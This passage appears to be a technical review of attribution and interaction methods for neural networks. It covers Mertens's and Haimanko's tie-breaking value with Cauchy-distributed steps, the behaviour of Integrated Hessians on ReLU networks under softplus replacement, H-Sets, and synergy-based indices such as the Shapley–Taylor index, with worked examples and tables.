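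With ties, the limit can depend on how we divide the features into steps. For max(x1, x2, x3) with baseline (0, 0, 0) and input (1, 1, 1), symmetry gives each feature a share of 1/3 if all have the same number of steps. If x3 instead has twice as many steps as each of the others, the random path still approaches the diagonal, but x3 fluctuates less around it. Its fluctuations are approximately normal, with a standard deviation √2 times smaller than those of x1 and x2, so x3 is less often the largest. An unpublished hand calculation gives it a share of 1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(2π), or about 0.304, while x1 and x2 receive about 0.348 each.

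Mertens (1983; journal version 1988), in *The Shapley Value in the Non Differentiable Case*, removes this dependence by taking the derivative at a point slightly off the diagonal, rather than on it, and averaging over random displacements. His examples include glove markets, where a complete set needs one glove of each of n types, so the worth of a group is the minimum of n quantities. *Value on a class of non-differentiable market games* (1981) established a unique value for such markets with a fixed n, provided that no player owns gloves of two types. Mertens covers a much larger class of games.

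We still have to choose the distribution of the displacements. Mertens requires the value to depend only on the game, not on how we approximate it. If we divide a group of players into m equal parts, the average displacement of the parts must therefore have the same distribution as each part's own displacement. The average of m independent normal variables is less spread out than any one of them, which rules out the normal distribution. The Cauchy distribution, with density 1/(π(1 + x²)), meets the condition because the average of m independent standard Cauchy variables is again standard Cauchy. Mertens proves that only Cauchy distributions and mixtures of them are possible. Their location and scale do not affect the result.

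### Haimanko's axioms and formula

Haimanko (2001), in *Cost sharing*, turns Mertens's value into a price mechanism and proves that it is unique on two classes of cost functions. One contains convex functions whose marginal costs never fall as production expands in fixed proportions. The other contains all continuous, piecewise-linear functions that are zero at the origin and never fall when a quantity rises. Both max(x1, x2) and ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) belong to both classes. The axioms are:

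- **Cost sharing:** the prices times the quantities sum to F(a).
- **Additivity:** the prices for F + G are the prices for F plus the prices for G.
- **Consistency:** if some goods affect the cost only through their sum, each has the price that the sum would have as a single good.
- **Rescaling invariance:** if the unit of a good changes, its price changes to match.
- **Monotonicity:** if F − G never falls when a quantity rises, no price for F is below the corresponding price for G.

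Haimanko's consistency axiom is stronger than that of Samet and colleagues, which applies only if the cost depends on the sum of all goods. Haimanko's version also applies if the goods fall into several groups and the cost depends on the sum within each group.

The dummy axiom follows from consistency and rescaling invariance. Let p be the price of a good that has no effect on the cost, and replace its quantity by 0.3·u + 0.7·v, where u and v are the quantities of two new goods. By consistency and rescaling invariance, the prices of the new goods are 0.3·p and 0.7·p. But neither good affects the cost, so they are interchangeable and their prices must be equal, which implies p = 0.

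Haimanko's formula needs two directional derivatives. The slope of F at the point x in the direction y is

dF(x; y) = lim (F(x + εy) − F(x))/ε as ε falls to 0

This slope exists at kinks. It is itself a function of y, and its own slope in a direction z is

dF(x; y; z) = lim (dF(x; y + εz) − dF(x; y))/ε as ε falls to 0

The price of good j is then

pⱼ(F, a) = E[ ∫₀¹ dF(ta; (a1·X1, …, an·Xn); eⱼ) dt ]

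Here X1, …, Xn are independent standard Cauchy variables, E is the average over them, and eⱼ is the direction in which only good j increases. For a piecewise-linear function, an infinitely small step in a random direction from a point on the path ends inside a linear region with probability 1. The formula averages the gradient there over the random directions. If the path itself is inside a linear region, every direction gives the same gradient and the formula reduces to the Aumann–Shapley price. The average exists even though the Cauchy distribution has no mean, because the slopes of F are bounded.

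The step in feature j is proportional to aⱼ, so the prices do not depend on units. Consistency explains the Cauchy distribution. A sum of independent terms aⱼ·Xⱼ has the same distribution as a single standard Cauchy variable times the sum of the aⱼ, so merging the goods of a group does not alter the group's random step. For example, consider

max(x1, x2, (x3 + x4)/2)

at (1, 1, 1, 1). By consistency and rescaling invariance, x3 and x4 together should receive what x3 receives in max(x1, x2, x3), which is 1/3. With Cauchy steps they do, and each receives 1/6. With normal steps, the average of X3 and X4 varies less than X1 or X2, and the pair receives only 0.304, as in the case of unequal steps.

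### Why the formula is unique

Haimanko's proof shows that any mechanism satisfying the axioms must average slopes in this way:

1. Rescaling turns every problem into one with a = (1, …, 1), so the path is the diagonal.
2. Additivity extends the mechanism to all piecewise-linear functions that are zero at the origin, including those that sometimes fall, by adding a steep linear function as in the proof of Theorem 5.
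3. By additivity and monotonicity, the price of good j is a weighted average of the slopes of F in xⱼ. The weights form a probability distribution over points of the input space and, on the diagonal, over directions away from it.
4. For functions whose kinks meet the diagonal at only finitely many points, the axioms force the Aumann–Shapley formula. A function can be steep near a point off the diagonal and almost flat along it, so the distribution can give no weight to points off the diagonal. On the diagonal, it must weight all values of t equally.
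5. Opposite directions must have equal weight.
6. Splitting one good into two links the distribution of directions for n goods to the distribution for n + 1 goods. Only independent Cauchy steps satisfy these links for every n.

For step 4, Haimanko relies on a theorem by Samet and colleagues. As printed, the theorem requires kinks with non-negative coefficients, but squeezing one feature at a time removes this restriction.

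Step 5 already covers the most common kind of tie, where only two linear pieces meet along the path. Half of all directions lead into each piece, so the price is the unweighted average of the two slopes. The Cauchy distribution is needed only where three or more pieces meet.

### Maximum and redundant ReLUs

For max(x1, x2) at (1, 1), the slope at a point (t, t) in the direction (y1, y2) is max(y1, y2). The derivative of max(y1, y2) with respect to y1 is 1 if y1 > y2 and 0 if y1 < y2. Since X1 and X2 have the same distribution, each case has probability 1/2, so the attributions are (1/2, 1/2). The theorems for networks allowed x1's share to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

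The formula contains only values of F, so two networks that compute the same function always receive the same attributions. Consider the network

ReLU(ReLU(x1 − x2)) − ReLU(x2 − x1) + x2

The network computes x1. Every small step off the diagonal leads to a point with gradient (1, 0), so Haimanko's rule gives the attributions (1, 0), whereas replacing the ReLUs with softplus gives (5/6, 1/6). Haimanko's rule also gives (1/2, 1/2) for max, no matter how many ReLUs are nested inside it. The rule therefore satisfies implementation invariance and the dummy axiom at ties, where softplus replacement can violate both.

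For some functions, the rule agrees with the Shapley value at ties and with IG elsewhere. *Shapley values non negatively weighted TU games* (2022) discusses a related connection through the Lovász extension, which turns a game with finitely many players into a piecewise-linear function. On each piece, the players' weights have a fixed order, and the gradient gives what each player adds when they join in that order. For example, min(x1, x2) is the Lovász extension of a game in which two players produce 1 together and nothing alone. If all weights are equal, the path lies where all the pieces meet. The random steps make every order equally likely, and averaging over orders gives the Shapley value. At (1, 3) there is no tie, so the rule gives min(x1, x2) its IG attributions of (1, 0).

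Haimanko's rule can also differ from IG where IG exists. For max(0, min(x1 − x2, x2 − x3)), the function that exposed the gap in Theorem 11, IG gives (0, 0, 0) at (1, 1, 1), while Haimanko's formula gives (1/12, 0, −1/12), the only answer his axioms allow. His formula gives x1 and x3 nonzero values because one in six random steps leads into the region where the function is positive.

His rule still jumps at ties, because one feature gets all the credit for max when the input moves slightly off the diagonal.

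### From costs to networks

The formula still applies to networks, even though they violate the assumption that costs never fall, because step 2 of the proof removes that assumption. However, prices are no longer guaranteed to be non-negative. For ReLU(x1 − x2) at (1, 1), half of the random steps lead to the gradient (1, −1) and half to (0, 0), so the attributions are (1/2, −1/2). Negative values are normal for attributions, although they would be odd as prices of goods.

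Consistency is harder to justify. It makes sense when the pixels of an image are split into smaller ones and the network uses only the sum within each original pixel, because the credit for a region should not depend on the resolution. But the axiom compares networks with different numbers of inputs, and many users need attributions for only one input size. If the number of features is fixed and greater than one, replacing the Cauchy steps with normal steps of the same form violates none of the other four axioms. Users who do not care about splitting and merging features therefore have no axiomatic reason to prefer Cauchy steps.

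The uniqueness theorem is also limited to Haimanko's two classes. A network that combines ReLU with softmax or GELU is usually neither piecewise linear nor convex. The directional derivatives may still exist for such a network, but the theorem does not show that the formula is the only one that satisfies the axioms. As Haimanko notes, uniqueness does not automatically carry over to smaller classes either, because the axioms then constrain fewer functions.

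Computing the average exactly is difficult when many pieces meet. Mertens reduces the problem to finding the probability of each ordering of k random linear functions, and there are k! orderings. His formula for the probability that n such functions are all positive includes an (n − 1)-dimensional integral and a sum over all 2ⁿ combinations of signs.

A program can avoid these expressions by sampling a new random direction at each point on the path. This takes no more points than an ordinary IG approximation, but the result is noisier. If a feature's slope is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the standard error is 0.029 with 300 points and 0.005 with 10,000, regardless of the number of features. Where only two pieces meet, using each direction together with its opposite removes this error. A completeness check cannot measure the sampling error, because every sampled gradient gives the correct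 total change along the path.

Taking an actual small step would cause numerical trouble, because the Cauchy distribution often produces extreme values. In a CIFAR10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, the largest draw is typically about 2,800 times the median size. A step short enough for that pixel would hardly move the others. A program can avoid the step by computing how each ReLU's input would change in the chosen direction. If the input is exactly zero, the program treats the ReLU as active when the change is positive and inactive when it is negative. This can fail if rounding makes an input that should be zero slightly positive or negative.

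Two arXiv searches, one for the Mertens value and one for Haimanko's rule, found no machine-learning paper that uses the rule. The economics index IDEAS lists six works that cite Mertens and gives titles for five of them. Those five concern game theory and the allocation of risk capital (the reserves a financial firm holds against losses).

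## Integrated Hessians: pairwise interactions after softplus replacement

Attributions to single features do not show whether two features act separately or together. *Explaining Explanations* illustrates this with a network that computes XOR, whose output is high only if exactly one of two features is on. With the baseline (0, 0), IG attributes zero to both features at (1, 1), because the output is the same as at the baseline. It also attributes zero to both at (0, 0), because that input is the baseline itself.

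The paper's own method, Integrated Hessians (IH), distinguishes the two inputs. At (0, 0) it again gives zeros, but at (1, 1) it gives each feature a main effect of 5.48 and two interaction terms of −5.48 each. Each feature raises the output on its own, but their interaction cancels the increase when both are present.

### Applying IG to its own attributions

The IG attribution to feature i depends on the input, so it is itself a function that IG can explain. IH defines the interaction of features i and j as the share of feature j in the attribution to feature i:

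Γᵢⱼ(x) = IGⱼ(x, x′, IGᵢ)

Let Δᵢ = xᵢ − x′ᵢ be the change in feature i from baseline to input. The formula for two different features follows in three steps:

1. At a point y, the attribution to feature i is (yᵢ − x′ᵢ) times the integral of ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + u(y − x′)) over u from 0 to 1.
2. Differentiating with respect to yⱼ, and moving the derivative inside the integral, turns the integrand into u·∂²F/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ.
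3. The outer IG integral moves y along the straight path, y = x′ + v(x − x′). The factor yᵢ − x′ᵢ becomes v·Δᵢ, and the outer formula contributes Δⱼ.

The result is

Γᵢⱼ(x) = Δᵢ·Δⱼ · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ uv · ∂²F/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (x′ + uv(x − x′)) du dv

If i = j, the factor yᵢ − x′ᵢ in step 1 also depends on the variable of differentiation, so the product rule adds a first-order term:

Γᵢᵢ(x) = Δᵢ · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + uv(x − x′)) du dv + Δᵢ² · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ uv · ∂²F/∂xᵢ² (x′ + uv(x − x′)) du dv

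For F = x1·x2 with baseline (0, 0), IG attributes x1·x2/2 to each feature. Applying IG again splits each attribution equally between the two features, so the two main-effect terms and the two interaction terms all equal x1·x2/4. A common objection to Integrated Hessians is that it therefore counts half of a pure product as main effects.

IH inherits most of its axioms from IG. At the baseline every IG attribution is zero, so completeness of the outer IG gives

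Σⱼ Γᵢⱼ(x) = IGᵢ(x)

Summing over i as well gives F(x) − F(x′), a property called **interaction completeness**. The diagonal term Γᵢᵢ is what remains of feature i's attribution after subtracting its interactions with other features, so the paper calls it the main effect. If feature i has no such interactions, its main effect equals its IG attribution, a property called **self-completeness**. **Interaction symmetry** means that Γᵢⱼ = Γⱼᵢ. It holds if the second derivatives are continuous, because the order of differentiation then does not matter. Linearity and implementation invariance also carry over on smooth networks.

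One axiom needs a correction. The paper states that if features i and j are interchangeable and have equal values, then Γₖᵢ = Γₖⱼ for any feature k. This is true only if k is a third feature. For x1 + x2 at (1, 1), the features are interchangeable, but Γ₁₁ is 1 and Γ₁₂ is 0.

### What fails on a ReLU network

The second derivatives of a piecewise-linear network are zero wherever they exist, so every cross term is zero if the path crosses the kinks only at isolated points. The diagonal terms reduce to their first-order part.

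The double integrals become easier to evaluate as single ones. They depend on u and v only through the product t = uv, and the product of two independent uniform numbers has density −ln(t). Therefore

Γᵢⱼ(x) = Δᵢ·Δⱼ · ∫₀¹ (−t·ln t) · ∂²F/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

The first-order term of Γᵢᵢ likewise becomes a single integral with weight −ln(t).

For ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the gradient is (0, 0) up to t = 1/2 and (1, 1) afterwards. An unpublished hand calculation gives each feature a first-order term of 0.153, the integral of −ln(t) from 1/2 to 1. The cross terms are zero, so the four terms sum to 0.307, although the output rises by 1. Interaction completeness therefore fails, and the method assigns zero interaction to the two features even though the output stays at zero if only one of them changes.

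The error can also have the opposite sign. The function ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) computes XOR on inputs of 0 and 1. At (1, 1) the formulas give each feature a main effect of 0.693 and no interaction, so the terms sum to 1.386 instead of 0.

The mistake is in step 2 of the derivation, not in the definition of IH. *Explaining Explanations* notes in its appendix that moving a derivative inside an integral requires the integrand to have a continuous derivative, and ReLU violates this condition. The definition still makes sense for ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). Where x1 + x2 > 1, the IG attribution to x1 is x1·(1 − 1/(x1 + x2)), and its derivative with respect to x2 is x1/(x1 + x2)². At the point (t, t) this derivative equals 1/(4t), and integrating it from t = 1/2 to 1 gives ln(2)/4, or about 0.173. The raw ReLU network therefore has an interaction under the original definition, because changing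 x2 moves the point where the path crosses the kink.

Standard software misses this effect because it differentiates the gradient at fixed points on the path. A program could instead compute IG as an exact sum over linear regions, as ExactLine does, and differentiate the positions of the crossing points.

### The limit under softplus replacement

*Explaining Explanations* instead replaces each ReLU in the trained network with softplus and applies the formulas to the resulting smooth network. Both the 2020 preprint and the journal version give softplus as log(1 + exp(−βx))/β. The sign is wrong, because this function falls towards zero as x grows and so approximates ReLU(−x). The correct formula has exp(βx), which the proof in the appendix uses.

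The second derivative of softplus is a bump of area 1 that narrows around the kink as β grows. For ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), the softplus argument along the path is 2t − 1, so the bump is centered at t = 1/2. The argument changes twice as fast as t, so the bump's area with respect to t is 1/2.

In the limit, the integral picks out the weight at the crossing and multiplies it by the area:

Γ₁₂ → 1/2 · (−1/2 · ln(1/2)) = ln(2)/4 ≈ 0.173

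This agrees with the direct calculation on the ReLU network. IG attributes 1/2 to each feature for every β, so each main effect tends to 1/2 − 0.173 = 0.327. The table shows unpublished hand calculations of how the values approach the limit.

| Activation | Each cross term | Each main effect | Sum of all four terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0.153 | 0.307 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 0.059 | 0.441 | 1 |
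| Softplus, β = 10 | 0.169 | 0.331 | 1 |
| Softplus, β = 100 | 0.173 | 0.327 | 1 |
| Limit β → ∞ | 0.173 | 0.327 | 1 |

The row for β = 1 satisfies completeness exactly, but its cross terms are only about a third of their limit. A completeness check therefore does not show whether β is large enough.

The same softplus limit gives the XOR function main effects of 0.347 and cross terms of −0.347. They sum to zero and have the same signs as in the paper's XOR network.

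More generally, suppose that the path crosses the kinks of a piecewise-linear network one at a time. At each crossing, let t be the position on the path and J the change in the gradient. Then

Γᵢⱼ → Σ (−t·ln t) · (Jᵢ·Δᵢ)·(Jⱼ·Δⱼ) / (J₁·Δ₁ + … + Jₙ·Δₙ)

with one summand for each crossing. The interactions can be much larger than the change in output if the features push a ReLU in opposite directions. In the toy loan network ReLU(−1.7·age + income + 3), the score rises by 2 when age rises by 10 and income by 20. The path crosses the kink at t = 1/3, where the change in slope times the change in the feature is −17 for age and 20 for income. Each cross term is therefore −41.5, while the main effects are 30.2 for age and 54.8 for income. The positive main effect of age is hard to interpret, because a higher age never raises the score.

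### Kinks at the baseline

The weight −t·ln(t) scales each kink's contribution to the interactions. It is zero at both ends of the path and reaches its maximum of 0.368 at t = 0.368, so a kink near the baseline contributes little even if the slope changes sharply there.

As a result, Integrated Hessians misses interactions in networks without biases (the constant terms added in each layer) when the baseline is zero. Multiplying the input of such a ReLU network by a positive number multiplies every unit's value by the same number, so no unit changes sign. The straight path from zero to a typical input therefore stays in one linear region and touches the kinks only at its starting point. After softplus replacement, the second derivatives are large only for t of order 1/β. Their height is of order β, so the area under them does not vanish, but Integrated Hessians gives this part of the path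 a weight of order ln(β)/β, so all cross terms tend to zero as β grows.

As an example, the table gives the cross term Γ₁₂ for the function max(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2 with baseline (0, 0). The values come from unpublished hand calculations.

| Input | β = 10 | β = 100 | β = 1,000 | β = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | −0.134 | −0.045 | −0.008 | −0.001 |
| (1, 0.9) | −0.530 | −1.029 | −0.247 | −0.039 |
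| (1, 1) | −0.625 | −6.25 | −62.5 | −625 |

The interaction tends to zero for the first two inputs, although it first grows in the second row. Computing interactions at a single β would give a substantial negative value for (1, 0.9), but its size depends mainly on the choice of β.

The function max is not a sum of a function of x1 and a function of x2. Switching the features on separately raises the output by 1 and by 0.9, but switching on both raises it by only 1, which gives an interaction of −0.9. IH misses this interaction and gives zero in the limit. Zero is defensible if one accepts IG, which attributes the whole output at (1, 0.9) to x1 because x2 never affects the output along the path.

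On a network without biases, the raw ReLU formulas pass the completeness check, so nothing in the result indicates that interactions are missing. The main effects alone sum to the output because the gradient is constant along the path and the weight −ln(t) integrates to 1.

A different baseline can remove the blind spot. With baseline (0, 1) and input (1, 0), the path for max crosses the diagonal halfway, and Γ₁₂ tends to 0.173. *Explaining Explanations* also proposes Expected Hessians, which averages the interactions over baselines drawn from the training data. The method is meant to avoid choosing a single baseline, but it helps here too because many of the paths cross kinks away from their starting points.

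### Whether softplus preserves interactions

To justify softplus replacement, the paper relies on a result by Dombrowski and colleagues about outputs and first-order attributions. That result doesn't justify the replacement for interactions, because two functions can have similar values and slopes but very different second derivatives. At ReLU's kink, the second derivative of softplus is β/4, so it grows as softplus approximates ReLU more closely.

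A better justification is that the area under the bump is fixed. The interactions therefore converge, even though the second derivatives do not, as long as the path crosses the kinks at isolated points.

This protection disappears at a tie. The path for max at (1, 1) runs along the kink, so the second derivative has size β/4 at every point instead of only near a crossing. The weight −t·ln(t) integrates to 1/4, so the cross term is −β/16, as in the last row of the table, and each main effect is 1/2 + β/16. The four terms still sum to 1, but each grows in magnitude without limit as β increases. IG is more stable in this case, since its attributions after softplus replacement are (1/2, 1/2) for every β.

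Redundant ReLUs can even create an interaction where there is none. The network

ReLU(ReLU(x1 − x2)) − ReLU(x2 − x1) + x2

computes x1, so x2 has no effect. After softplus replacement, the cross term at (1, 1) is β/144, or about 6.9 at β = 1,000. Softplus replacement thus breaks implementation invariance at ties for IH as it does for IG, and Gaussian smoothing of the network's output again avoids the failure.

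### Sharpness and the number of integration points

Software approximates the double integral by a sum over a grid of values for u and v. The narrower the bump, the finer the grid has to be. Theorem 1 of *Explaining Explanations* considers a single unit, softplus(w·x), with d features and a zero baseline. It bounds the number k of points needed for an error of at most ε by

k ≤ O(d·β²/ε)

In the proof, the second derivative decreases monotonically along a path that starts at the kink, so the integral lies between the left and right sums over the grid, and the difference between these sums bounds the error. The mean value theorem bounds this difference in terms of the third derivative of softplus, whose absolute value is at most β²/(6√3). The preprint's proof drops a factor of 1/k, and restoring it gives the stated order. For IG, the same argument uses the second derivative instead of the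 third and gives O(d·β/ε).

Halving β thus reduces the bound for IH by a factor of four. However, the bound is looser than necessary. The second derivative of softplus lies between 0 and β/4, so the difference between the left and right sums is of order β/k even without the mean value theorem. A number of points proportional to β is therefore enough in this setting.

Theorem 1 also concerns a network without a bias, where all interactions vanish as β grows. With a bias, the second derivative peaks inside the integration path, and a coarse grid can miss or overcount the peak. For ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) at (1, 1) with β = 1,000, the exact cross term is 0.173. An unpublished hand calculation gives 0.153 on a 17 × 17 grid and 0.772 on an 18 × 18 grid. The second grid has two points exactly on the kink, where the second derivative is 250. At β = 10,000, the two grids give 0.000 and 7.72.

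The paper reports that fewer than 300 samples are generally enough to approximately satisfy interaction completeness, and that about 50 are often enough. The 17 × 17 grid has 289 points, so this advice cannot apply to every β.

The preprint tests the effect of β in deeper networks, using randomly initialised networks with 5 and 10 hidden layers of 50 units each and 10 random inputs with 100 features. For each β, it measures how far the sum of all interactions is from the change in output. This error falls faster with the number of points when β is small, and the effect is stronger in the deeper network. Because the test compares the interactions with the output of the softplus network rather than that of the original ReLU network, it favours a small β and does not measure the distortion that a small β introduces.

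A user can guard against both problems by computing the interactions at several values of β, using more integration points for larger values. If the interactions converge as β grows, they describe the ReLU network. If they keep growing, the path probably runs along a kink. Interactions that shrink towards zero suggest that the relevant kinks lie at the baseline.

### Experiments

Most of the paper's experiments do not test softplus replacement, because the networks were smooth from the start. The timing experiment used a softplus network with five layers of 128 units and computed all pairwise interactions for 1,000 inputs. IH was slower than several competing methods when there were few features, but faster than many of them at 500 features. Those methods need at least one evaluation of the network for each pair, whereas a graphics processor can compute the second derivatives for IH in parallel.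 The slowest competing method was the Shapley Interaction Index, which extends the Shapley value to pairs by averaging over subsets of the other features. Even an approximation with 200 samples would have taken an estimated 1,000 hours for 500 features.

The main test on a ReLU network adapts a benchmark called Remove and Retrain. The data had 10 independent, normally distributed features, and the label was a weighted sum of 20 interactions, drawn at random from the 45 possible pairs. A network with three layers of 64 ReLU units learned to predict the label almost perfectly. Each method then ranked the interactions by strength. Starting with the highest-ranked pair, the experimenters multiplied its contribution to the label by random noise, retrained the network five times and measured the error. A method does well if the error rises quickly, which means it ranked the strongest interactions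 first.

*Explaining Explanations* repeats the test with five kinds of interaction: tanh(xᵢ + xⱼ), cos(xᵢ + xⱼ), the product, the maximum and the minimum. The main text of the 2020 preprint claims that Integrated Hessians (IH) beat all existing methods on every kind, but its appendix says the Shapley Interaction Index did equally well. The journal version corrects the claim and reports that IH did better than all the heuristic methods and as well as the two based on Shapley values.

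This is good evidence that IH with softplus replacement can rank interactions in a small ReLU network. It does not show that their sizes are right, because the test uses only their order. The preprint also does not state the β used. The results for maximum and minimum do not contradict the blind spot, because the blind spot concerns networks without biases in the limit of large β.

Another experiment in the preprint measured how well each method's ranking of interactions agreed with the true interactions. Each dataset had five features, and the label combined all ten pairs with different coefficients, using products in one dataset and minima or maxima in the other. The networks had two hidden layers with tanh activations. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement. For "Overall", the absolute values of the interactions were averaged across inputs before the correlation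 was computed.

| Method | Products, overall | Products, per input | Min/max, overall | Min/max, per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 1.000 | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.313 |
| Shapley Interaction Index | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.271 |
| Second derivative at the input | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | −0.086 |
| Neural Interaction Detection | 0.855 | – | 0.878 | – |
| Contextual Decomposition | 0.794 | 0.002 | −0.285 | 0.000 |

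Neural Interaction Detection infers interactions from a network's weights and gives no results for individual inputs. Contextual Decomposition splits each unit's value into a part due to a chosen group of features and a remainder.

The overall correlations barely distinguish the best methods, because even the second derivative at a single point reaches 1.000. The correlations per input show that integrating along a path helps, at least for products. For minima and maxima, none of the methods explains individual inputs well. Since tanh is smooth, these results do not show how softplus replacement would affect a ReLU network trained on the same data.

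The applications also used smooth networks. The language model DistilBERT has GELU activations, so it needed no softplus replacement. In the sentence "this movie was not bad", IH found a positive interaction between "not" and "bad" that a simpler convolutional network did not capture.

Another network, with tanh activations, predicted how leukaemia cells respond to pairs of drugs. IH found a strong negative interaction between Venetoclax and Artemisinin. Measurements of each drug alone, which the network had not been given, supported this, as interaction values were higher in the samples where the drugs reinforced each other (p = 0.00023). This is a stronger test than judging whether an interaction seems plausible, but it covers only one pair of drugs.

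### A different substitute for ReLU

A recent method for image classifiers avoids softplus. Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026), in *H-Sets*, report that it produced noisy interaction patterns. Their method uses second derivatives only to find groups of interacting pixels:

1. A segmentation model divides the image into regions, and the pixel with the highest IG attribution in a region becomes the starting point.
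2. The method adds pixels whose mixed second derivative with the starting pixel exceeds a threshold of 0.5. It then continues from the added pixels until the group has 2,000 features (3,000 for a dataset of bird photographs).
3. It scores each group by integrating first derivatives along the path from the baseline, in directions that change only pixels of the group.

In place of ReLU, Mehrotra and colleagues print the function

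h(z) = 1 + z/√(z² + τ) for z < 0, and z/√(z² + τ) for z ≥ 0

where τ is a small positive number. This function approximates the derivative of ReLU, not ReLU itself, because it tends to 0 for very negative z and to 1 for large z. It is not smooth, since it drops from nearly 1 to 0 at z = 0. Half of the first branch, (1 + z/√(z² + τ))/2, is the derivative of the smooth function (z + √(z² + τ))/2, which does approximate ReLU.

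On both branches the slope of h is τ/(z² + τ)^(3/2), a bump like the second derivative of softplus but with much heavier tails. At τ = 0.001 it peaks at 31.6 and is still 0.87 at a distance of 0.1 from the kink, where a softplus with the same peak has a second derivative of about 0.0004. The second derivative at a single input therefore depends on many more units with the substitute than with softplus, where it depends on the few units close to their kinks. This may explain why the interactions looked less noisy, but Mehrotra and colleagues give no numerical comparison of the two functions.

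They test the whole method on 1,000 correctly classified images per dataset. They score it with ROAD, which removes the most important pixels step by step, fills the gaps from their surroundings and measures how far the network's performance falls. The table gives the ImageNet scores, and higher scores are better. MoXI is a competing method that uses ideas from game theory to build groups of image patches.

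| Network | IG | MoXI | DeepLIFT | H-Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.431 | 0.34 |
| ResNet101 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.224 | 0.26 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.425 | 0.38 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.348 | 0.37 |

H-Sets scores higher than IG and MoXI on all four networks and on the bird photographs. DeepLIFT, which does not detect interactions, scores higher than H-Sets on VGG16 and DenseNet121. H-Sets is also slow, averaging between 16 and 46 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with at most 0.25 seconds for IG.

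The second derivatives may contribute little to these scores. Varying the threshold from 0.1 to 0.8 on MobileNetV3 left the score between 0.37 and 0.41, with no clear trend. Choosing the starting pixels at random instead of by IG lowered the score on every network, for example from 0.38 to 0.30 on DenseNet121. The threshold also excludes negative interactions, so the two arguments of a max would never join the same group through their own second derivative.

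The axioms claimed for H-Sets do not all hold either. The method takes the absolute value of each directional derivative, so a network F and its negative −F receive the same scores. Linearity requires the scores to change sign.

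## Interaction methods defined on monomials and Taylor series

Integrated Hessians (IH) credits half of the product x1·x2 to main effects, although neither feature changes the output alone. To compare such choices, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, split a function into parts that each belong to one set of features and characterise an interaction method by how it divides each part. Linearity extends the rule to sums of parts, and a continuity axiom extends it from polynomials to analytic functions.

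### Synergy functions

Let x_S be the input in which the features in the set S keep their values from x and all other features take their baseline values. The synergy function of S is

φ_S(F)(x) = Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|T|} · F(x_T)

where |S| is the number of features in S. For a single feature, this is the change in output when only that feature moves away from the baseline. For a pair with baseline (0, 0), it is

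φ₁₂(F)(x) = F(x1, x2) − F(x1, 0) − F(0, x2) + F(0, 0)

which is the joint effect minus the two separate effects. The table gives the synergies of three functions for inputs between 0 and 1.

| Function | φ₁ | φ₂ | φ₁₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(x1, x2) | x1 | x2 | −min(x1, x2) |
| ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) | 0 | 0 | ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) |
| x1^100·x2 | 0 | 0 | x1^100·x2 |

At (1, 1), max has a synergy of 1 for each feature, because either one alone raises the output by 1, and a synergy of −1 for the pair, which corrects the double counting. The other two functions consist entirely of pair synergy. So does any monomial (a product of powers) containing both x1 and x2, because it is zero whenever either feature is zero.

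Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that synergies are the only way to assign interactions to all sets of features that satisfies four axioms. The first is completeness, and the second requires zero interaction for any set containing a dummy feature. The third is a weak form of linearity, under which adding a function that has no interaction for a set S leaves the interaction of S unchanged. The fourth, the baseline test, requires zero interaction for S if the output stays constant when the features in S vary and the rest stay at the baseline.

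The proof is by induction on the size of the feature set S. Let F_S be F with all features outside S fixed at the baseline. F and F_S are equal whenever only features in S vary, so by the baseline test and weak linearity they have the same interaction for S. Only subsets of S can have nonzero interactions in F_S, and completeness determines the sum of these interactions. Subtracting the already known interactions of the smaller subsets from this sum gives the interaction for S.

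None of these steps requires a derivative or even continuity, so the theorem covers ReLU networks at every input, including ties. However, the result depends heavily on the baseline. For max with baseline (0, 1) and input (1, 0), the pair's synergy is 1 instead of −1. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that these methods may be unsuitable for a model without a baseline that represents absent features.

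### Indices that use only function values

With n features there are 2ⁿ synergies, so users usually want results only for sets of up to k features. A method then has to divide the synergies of larger sets among these smaller sets. The Shapley value is the case k = 1, and it splits each synergy equally among the features in its set. For max at (1, 1), each feature receives its own synergy of 1 plus half of the pair's synergy of −1, for a total of 1/2.

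Two older indices extend the Shapley value to pairs. Both use the discrete second derivative

δᵢⱼF(T) = F(T ∪ {i, j}) − F(T ∪ {i}) − F(T ∪ {j}) + F(T)

where F(T) stands for the output when only the features in T have their input values.

The Shapley interaction index treats i and j as one player, puts all players in random order and averages δᵢⱼF over the sets of features that come before the pair. According to *Faith-Shap* (2022), Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens derived the index from linearity, symmetry, dummy and a recursive axiom. The recursive axiom requires the interaction of i and j to equal the Shapley value of i when j is always present, minus the Shapley value of i when j is always absent. The index does not satisfy completeness.

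Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, replace the recursive axiom with completeness. They add an axiom called interaction distribution, which forbids a method from passing any part of a larger synergy to sets smaller than k. Only one index satisfies all the axioms. For k = 2, each feature receives its own synergy, and each pair receives

(2/n) · Σ_T δᵢⱼF(T) / C(n−1, |T|)

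where T runs over all sets without i and j, and C(n−1, |T|) is the number of ways to choose |T| items from n − 1.

| Index at (1, 1), baseline (0, 0) | max(x1, x2): each feature, pair, sum | ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1): each feature, pair, sum |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/2, −1, 0 | 1/2, 1, 2 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 1, −1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |

The output rises by 1 in both cases, so only the Shapley–Taylor values are complete.

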